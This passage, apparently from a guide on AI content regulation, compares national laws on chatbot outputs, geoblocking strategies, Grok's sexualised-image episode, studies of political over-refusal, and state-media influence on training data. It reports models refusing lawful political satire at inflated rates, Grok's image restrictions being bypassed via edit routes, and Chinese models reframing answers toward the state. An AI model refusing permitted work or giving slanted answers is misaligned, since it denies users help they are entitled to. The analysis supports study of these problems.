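The table covers duties to block, remove or avoid distorting outputs, and leaves out labels.

| Law | Outputs concerned | Who must act | When | Main penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: interim measures and GB/T 45654-2025 | 31 risks, from subversion to privacy | Provider of a public service | Tests before launch, correction afterwards | Suspension, and fines under other laws | In force; the standard is recommended |
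| EU: AI Act ban | Realistic intimate images without consent, child sexual abuse material | Provider, and anyone who uses a system to make them | Safeguards before sale, correction afterwards | €35 million or 7% of turnover | In force since 2 December |
| EU: Digital Services Act | Illegal content and wider risks to society | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | Regular risk assessments | 6% of turnover | Extra duties start at the end of December |
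| UK: Online Safety Act | Illegal content | Services with search or sharing | Risk assessment, then prevention | £18 million or 10% of revenue | In force; extension to more chatbots under consultation |
| US: Take It Down Act | Published intimate images without consent | Publisher, and platforms after a request | After publication | Prison for publishers, civil penalties for platforms | In force |
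| California: companion chatbots | Self-harm content, sexual pictures for minors | Operator | Procedures during operation | Losses or $1,000 per violation | In force |
| US: draft FTC statement | Answers steered towards undisclosed aims | Developer, possibly deployer | After the fact | Order to stop, then civil penalties | Proposed |
| India: 2026 rules | Unlawful synthetic audio and pictures | Services that create or host them | Prevention, and removal within three hours of an order | Loss of immunity | In force |
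| Japan: AI Promotion Act | None listed | Companies, by cooperating | After the fact | None | In force |

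## Applying many countries' laws at one gate

A company that serves many countries with one model needs a plan for outputs that are lawful in one place and criminal in another. Suppose the satirist now wants the flyer to show the king of Thailand asleep on the throne. Insulting him can lead to prison in Thailand but not in Australia.

### Five ways to handle different laws

The company has five main options:

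1. Apply the strictest rule to everyone. If any country it serves forbids an output, the gate blocks that output everywhere.
2. Keep a common core of rules and add national ones. Every user gets the core, which might cover weapons and child abuse, and each account also gets the rules of the country where its owner registered it.
3. Geoblock, which means applying a restriction only to users who appear to be in a given territory when they make the request.
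4. Run separate products, such as a Thai version with its own policy and perhaps its own model.
5. Withdraw from the country.

The options give different results for someone in Sydney, someone in Bangkok, and a Sydney resident on holiday in Bangkok:

| Option | In Sydney | In Bangkok | Tourist in Bangkok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule | No flyer | No flyer | No flyer |
| Core plus national rules | Flyer | No flyer | Flyer |
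| Geoblocking | Flyer | No flyer | No flyer |
| Separate products | Flyer | No flyer | Flyer, if the Australian product works abroad |
| Withdrawal | Flyer | No chatbot | No chatbot until the flight home |

The second option may put the tourist at risk. Thai law applies to everybody in Thailand, so the police could arrest someone who hands out a flyer made with an Australian account. A company can avoid this by combining the second and third options and choosing the national rules by location.

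Applying the strictest rule on each subject to every user is the only option that works without knowing where users are, but it blocks more lawful output with every country the company enters. If 50 countries each forbid one subject that the other 49 allow, every user loses access to 50 subjects, 49 of which are legal in that user's country.

Withdrawing from Thailand leaves the rest of the world unaffected, but people there lose help with recipes and homework as well as flyers. A state can also cut off access itself, as China did when it began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023 (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*).

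### How a gate learns where a user is

The easiest clue to a user's location to obtain is the network address that comes with every request, which commercial databases map to a country. Someone in Bangkok can hide their location with a VPN, which relays traffic through a server elsewhere. The tourist may do so by accident, because mobile operators often route a visitor's data through the home network. The tourist's phone then appears to be in Australia when roaming and in Thailand on the hotel's wi-fi, so a geoblock could allow the flyer on one connection and block it on the other.

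The address is even less useful when a business builds its own product on the model, because the request then reaches the developer's gate from the business's server, which may be in Virginia wherever the user is. The developer has to rely on the business either to pass on the user's country or to apply the national rules.

The country recorded on an account stays the same when the user travels, but people who emigrate often keep their old accounts. Some services check the country with a phone number. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran et al., 2026) reports that Chinese chatbots commonly require a code sent by text message and accept numbers from only a few countries. Some accept only mainland Chinese numbers, which are linked to identity cards. Such a number is harder to fake than a network address, but requiring one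 removes the user's anonymity.

Billing details show which country a payment card was issued in, but free users may have no card on file, and an employee's account may use the card of a head office on another continent.

Users can also declare their age or nationality, but they may lie. Checking passports would catch most of the lies, but the company would have to protect the passport data, and some honest users would refuse to provide it. Anthropic had no such check when the US export order of June 2026 made access depend on nationality.

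Combining signals helps, but the operator still has to decide what to do when the signals conflict. If the gate applies Thai rules whenever any signal points to Thailand, it blocks the flyer for a Thai student in Melbourne who still has a Thai phone number. If it applies them only when every signal agrees, a Bangkok resident using a VPN gets the flyer. Setting a threshold involves the same tradeoff between false positives and false negatives, but here the uncertainty is about the user instead of the output.

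### When two laws conflict

When two countries' laws differ, a company can usually comply with both. Australia allows the flyer but doesn't require any company to draw it, so a gate that blocks it everywhere complies with both countries' laws. Australians then can't use the system to make a flyer that their own law allows.

A true conflict arises when one law requires what another forbids. The gate can still comply with both laws if they cover different users, by treating those users differently, but not if they cover the same user. Federal consumer law, as interpreted in the draft FTC statement, might conflict with Colorado's AI Act in this way. Both would apply to the same user in Denver, so knowing the user's location wouldn't help.

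Some laws also apply outside the country that made them. Thai law covers insults to the king made abroad, so a company that tried to obey it completely would have to block the flyer in Sydney too. In practice, a company with staff or bank accounts in Bangkok has much more reason to worry about this than one without.

Law alone doesn't settle what the company should do. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, points to the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under Principle 23, companies facing conflicting requirements should look for ways to honour internationally recognised human rights. The Board considers laws against criticising rulers incompatible with those rights. It describes geoblocking as a less restrictive way to comply with such laws, since the material stays available elsewhere.

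Geoblocking still denies the flyer to people in Thailand, who have the most reason to want it. A company that takes the UN principle seriously might therefore challenge the demand before geoblocking, though the government might then block the whole service. The Board says it is unclear what principles AI companies apply to such demands. It wants them to publish their policies on these demands and tell users which country's restriction affected an answer.

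### Grok's image restrictions in January 2026

The social network X geoblocked one kind of image and blocked another worldwide. In late December 2025, its users began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for pictures of real people in bikinis or lingerie, often in provocative poses. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, the targets included private individuals as well as public figures, and Grok's image generator produced thousands of sexualised images in one 24-hour period. DW reported a global backlash over sexualised pictures of women and children.

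Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and California opened an investigation, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. Other governments demanded internal data or threatened to suspend the service. At first, journalists who asked about the problem received only the reply "legacy media lies".

X began by limiting image editing to paying subscribers. TechSpot found that the limit applied only to requests made in public replies to Grok, and that free users could still edit pictures on the desktop site or by long-pressing an image in the app.

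On 14 January, X announced two further restrictions:

- Everywhere in the world, the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.
- In places where such pictures are illegal, Grok on X would no longer generate new images of real people in bikinis or underwear.

The difference between the rules makes some technical sense, because an uploaded photograph is good evidence that an edit involves a real person, while a request for a new picture may include only a name or a description. That would justify a less accurate block on new pictures, but not one that applies only in some countries.

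Geoblocking also suits this harm much less well than it suits the flyer. Thailand's law against insulting the king restricts speech in Thailand, so a block there roughly matches it. A fake picture of a woman in London harms her wherever its maker lives. Blocking the request in Britain helps protect X from British law, but somebody in a country with no law against such pictures can still make one and post it where her colleagues will see it.

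The new restrictions had gaps at first. The Washington Times (2026) found on 15 January that free users could still alter pictures through an edit button, and staff at The Verge could still undress people in photographs and put Musk in a bikini. X's announcement also didn't mention the standalone Grok site. These tests came a day after the announcement, so they can't show how well the restrictions worked later. Still, a policy that covers every country can leave a route to the model open, because each route needs its own connection to the gate.

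### The Oversight Board's test of political speech

Grok's geoblock was deliberate. The Oversight Board tested whether restrictive laws also affect, intentionally or not, what people elsewhere can get from a model. In March 2026, its researchers sent requests from an Australian network address to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The requests concerned five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

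In each place, the researchers chose four targets, such as a named leader, that leader's office, a governing institution and the government as a whole. They used seven request templates and repeated each request five times. After excluding technical failures, they had 13,524 responses. A classifier labeled each response as a refusal or compliance, and it agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample.

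Two of the templates asked for critical material, one for a protest flyer and one for a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests when they were about the permissive places and 34% when they were about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places. The confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27, so the size of the difference is much less certain than its direction.

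The other templates showed no such gap. Models declined to give a political opinion 41% of the time for both groups and refused nearly all requests for material about violence.

The models' reasons were often inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, once explaining, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country," but it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro said it was "unable to generate content that critiques the King of Thailand" or breaks Thailand's law on insulting him, although the request came from Australia.

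The study can't show whether training data, later tuning or a gate produced the gap. The researchers switched off the cloud hosts' optional filters and received no error codes for blocked answers, so those filters are an unlikely cause. Any restrictions the developers had built in remained in place. Writing as a Board member in *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor says that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

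Restrictive laws may not explain all the refusals. Taiwan strongly protects speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Models may be avoiding subjects that are contentious in their training data, whatever the local law.

The wording of the flyer request is another complication, because it began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned. A model could reasonably assume that someone would carry the flyer there and might go to prison for it. The Board worries about a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants to criticise China, but the request didn't describe that situation. The limerick request mentioned no protest, and models generally refused it less often.

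There were also only 80 different prompts, made by combining two templates, four targets and ten places. The thousands of responses come from repeating them across models. All the prompts were in English, and the companies have since released newer models. The Board's figures for individual models are also sometimes inconsistent. The Board writes that Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for critical material, but one of its tables lists a 25% refusal rate for that model on Taiwan. The totals are therefore more reliable than any ranking of companies.

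Even so, a gap of 20 percentage points across models from several companies is hard to dismiss. In effect, an Australian who asks about the Thai king is held to something close to the strictest country's rule, though perhaps nobody chose to apply that rule to everyone. A geoblock would have allowed the flyer in Sydney. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) contrasts this evidence with the FTC's draft statement on distorted answers, a statement whose premise he considers speculative.

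### State influence through training data

One possible cause is the text that models learn from. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces how Chinese state media could reach a model's answers.

About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages used for training, matched text from state-coordinated media. That is 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from this material 3–10% of the time, which suggests that they had trained on it.

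The researchers then further trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on state-coordinated text. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. In a separate test of commercial models, nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. They rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons.

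Across 37 countries, models also gave more favourable answers about a government in the country's main language where the press was less free. That result is a correlation, and the Llama experiment is stronger evidence of cause. But the experiment used a small, old model and doesn't prove that the same process explains commercial models' answers.

State media can influence a model's answers through search results as well as training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) introduces a collection of 118 million state media articles and finds that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. When models could look up articles about territorial disputes, state media aimed at foreign readers made their answers differ more between languages.

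A policy gate can do little about this bias. An answer that is slightly too favorable to a government breaks no rule, so the gate releases it. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many answers, as these researchers did.

### Chinese models, hosted and downloaded

Chinese models are useful for testing where a restriction is located, because people can often use the same model through its maker's service or as a download. Their political restrictions are well documented. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, while the five American ones refused less than 3%. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so general caution or weaker technology can't fully explain it. Pan and Xu note that their study doesn't prove regulation caused the refusals.

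Some of these restrictions clearly come from gates. Ablove and colleagues examined the network traffic of five hosted Chinese chatbots in March 2025 and found separate filters on prompts, search results and answers. When asked who leads China, Qwen's service sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, then replaced it on the screen with a content warning. The prompt filters were very consistent, but of the 349 queries that the answer filters stopped at least once, only 29 were stopped in all five attempts, partly because the model words its answer differently each time.

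Smaller tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan showed no sign that the filters behaved differently by country. These services seem to have applied Chinese rules to everyone, at least in early 2025.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) comes close to isolating such a gate. It tested Kimi K2.6 on questions about companies' annual reports through two interfaces. Moonshot, the model's maker, refused 20 questions as "high risk" through its own interface, but the same model answered all 20 through another company's. Eight of the refusals concerned a Chinese drinks company whose report quotes a speech by Xi, and two concerned Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions protests in Hong Kong. Six concerned Nintendo, for no apparent reason. Testing only the second interface would not have revealed the filter.

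Other restrictions are in the model's weights, so they remain after it is downloaded. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 model avoided sensitive subjects even when run on a private computer. Its dataset contains about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models didn't treat as unsafe. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them and answered the other 97.3% with a stock statement favourable to China, which a count of refusals would miss. The title of *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) suggests that newer Chinese models that interpret pictures may be moving the same way.

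In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models requests that differed only in the country named. Chinese models refused more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They were also more reluctant to help organise people than to express an opinion, even when the event was a peaceful rally in support of the government. This fits earlier research showing that Chinese censors tolerate some criticism but suppress material that could bring crowds together.

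Liu and colleagues can't fully separate filters on a provider's servers from restrictions in the weights, but the difference between countries also appeared in open-weight models. Models derived from another model don't always inherit the restrictions in its weights. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model trained on its outputs said the evidence showed that the camps had existed.

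An Australian business that downloads a Chinese model therefore avoids Moonshot's or DeepSeek's gate, but the model's output may still reflect Chinese policy. The business would have to test the model on the subjects its customers care about. Adding its own gate wouldn't help, because a gate can't supply an answer that the model refuses to give.

### One rule in several languages

The language of a request can act as an unintended signal of the user's location. According to *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), six of eight models that answered questions about sensitive Chinese subjects factually in English refused or steered the answer when asked in Chinese. Someone in Sydney who asks in Chinese may therefore get a different answer from a neighbour who asks in English, even though the same law covers both.

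That test measured models, but gates can vary by language too. Ablove and colleagues sent each hosted service the same 80 queries in English, in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland, and in the traditional ones used in Taiwan. These are the numbers blocked at least once:

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
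| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Every service blocked more in Chinese than in English, though only Qwen's difference was large. The gate also stopped different queries depending on the language. On three of the services, the prompt filter blocked the same queries in simplified and traditional Chinese but mostly different ones in English. Qwen's filter blocked two questions about disputed territory when they were asked in English, though they usually got full answers in Chinese.

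These figures count blocks, not errors, so they don't show which language the gates judged more accurately. A classifier can be less accurate in one language if it was trained on fewer examples in that language. Suppose an operator applies the same written rule in English and Thai, using a threshold set on English text, and the gate catches 95% of threats in English but only 70% in Thai. Of 1,000 threats in each language, it would miss 50 in English and 300 in Thai.

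The subject of a text can have a similar effect. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* found that OpenAI's moderation service flagged sensitive Chinese topics more often than any other category, most commonly for violence. The topics it flagged most included a peasant rebellion and the one-child policy. A rule against violent content can therefore affect people who write about a violent history more than others.

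An operator can reduce the difference between languages by setting a separate threshold for each one. This requires labelled examples in every language, checked by people who know the local slang and politics. Rules added for individual countries need this work most. A rule about the Thai king, for example, will mostly apply to requests in Thai, so testing it in English would be a poor guide to how it works in Thailand.
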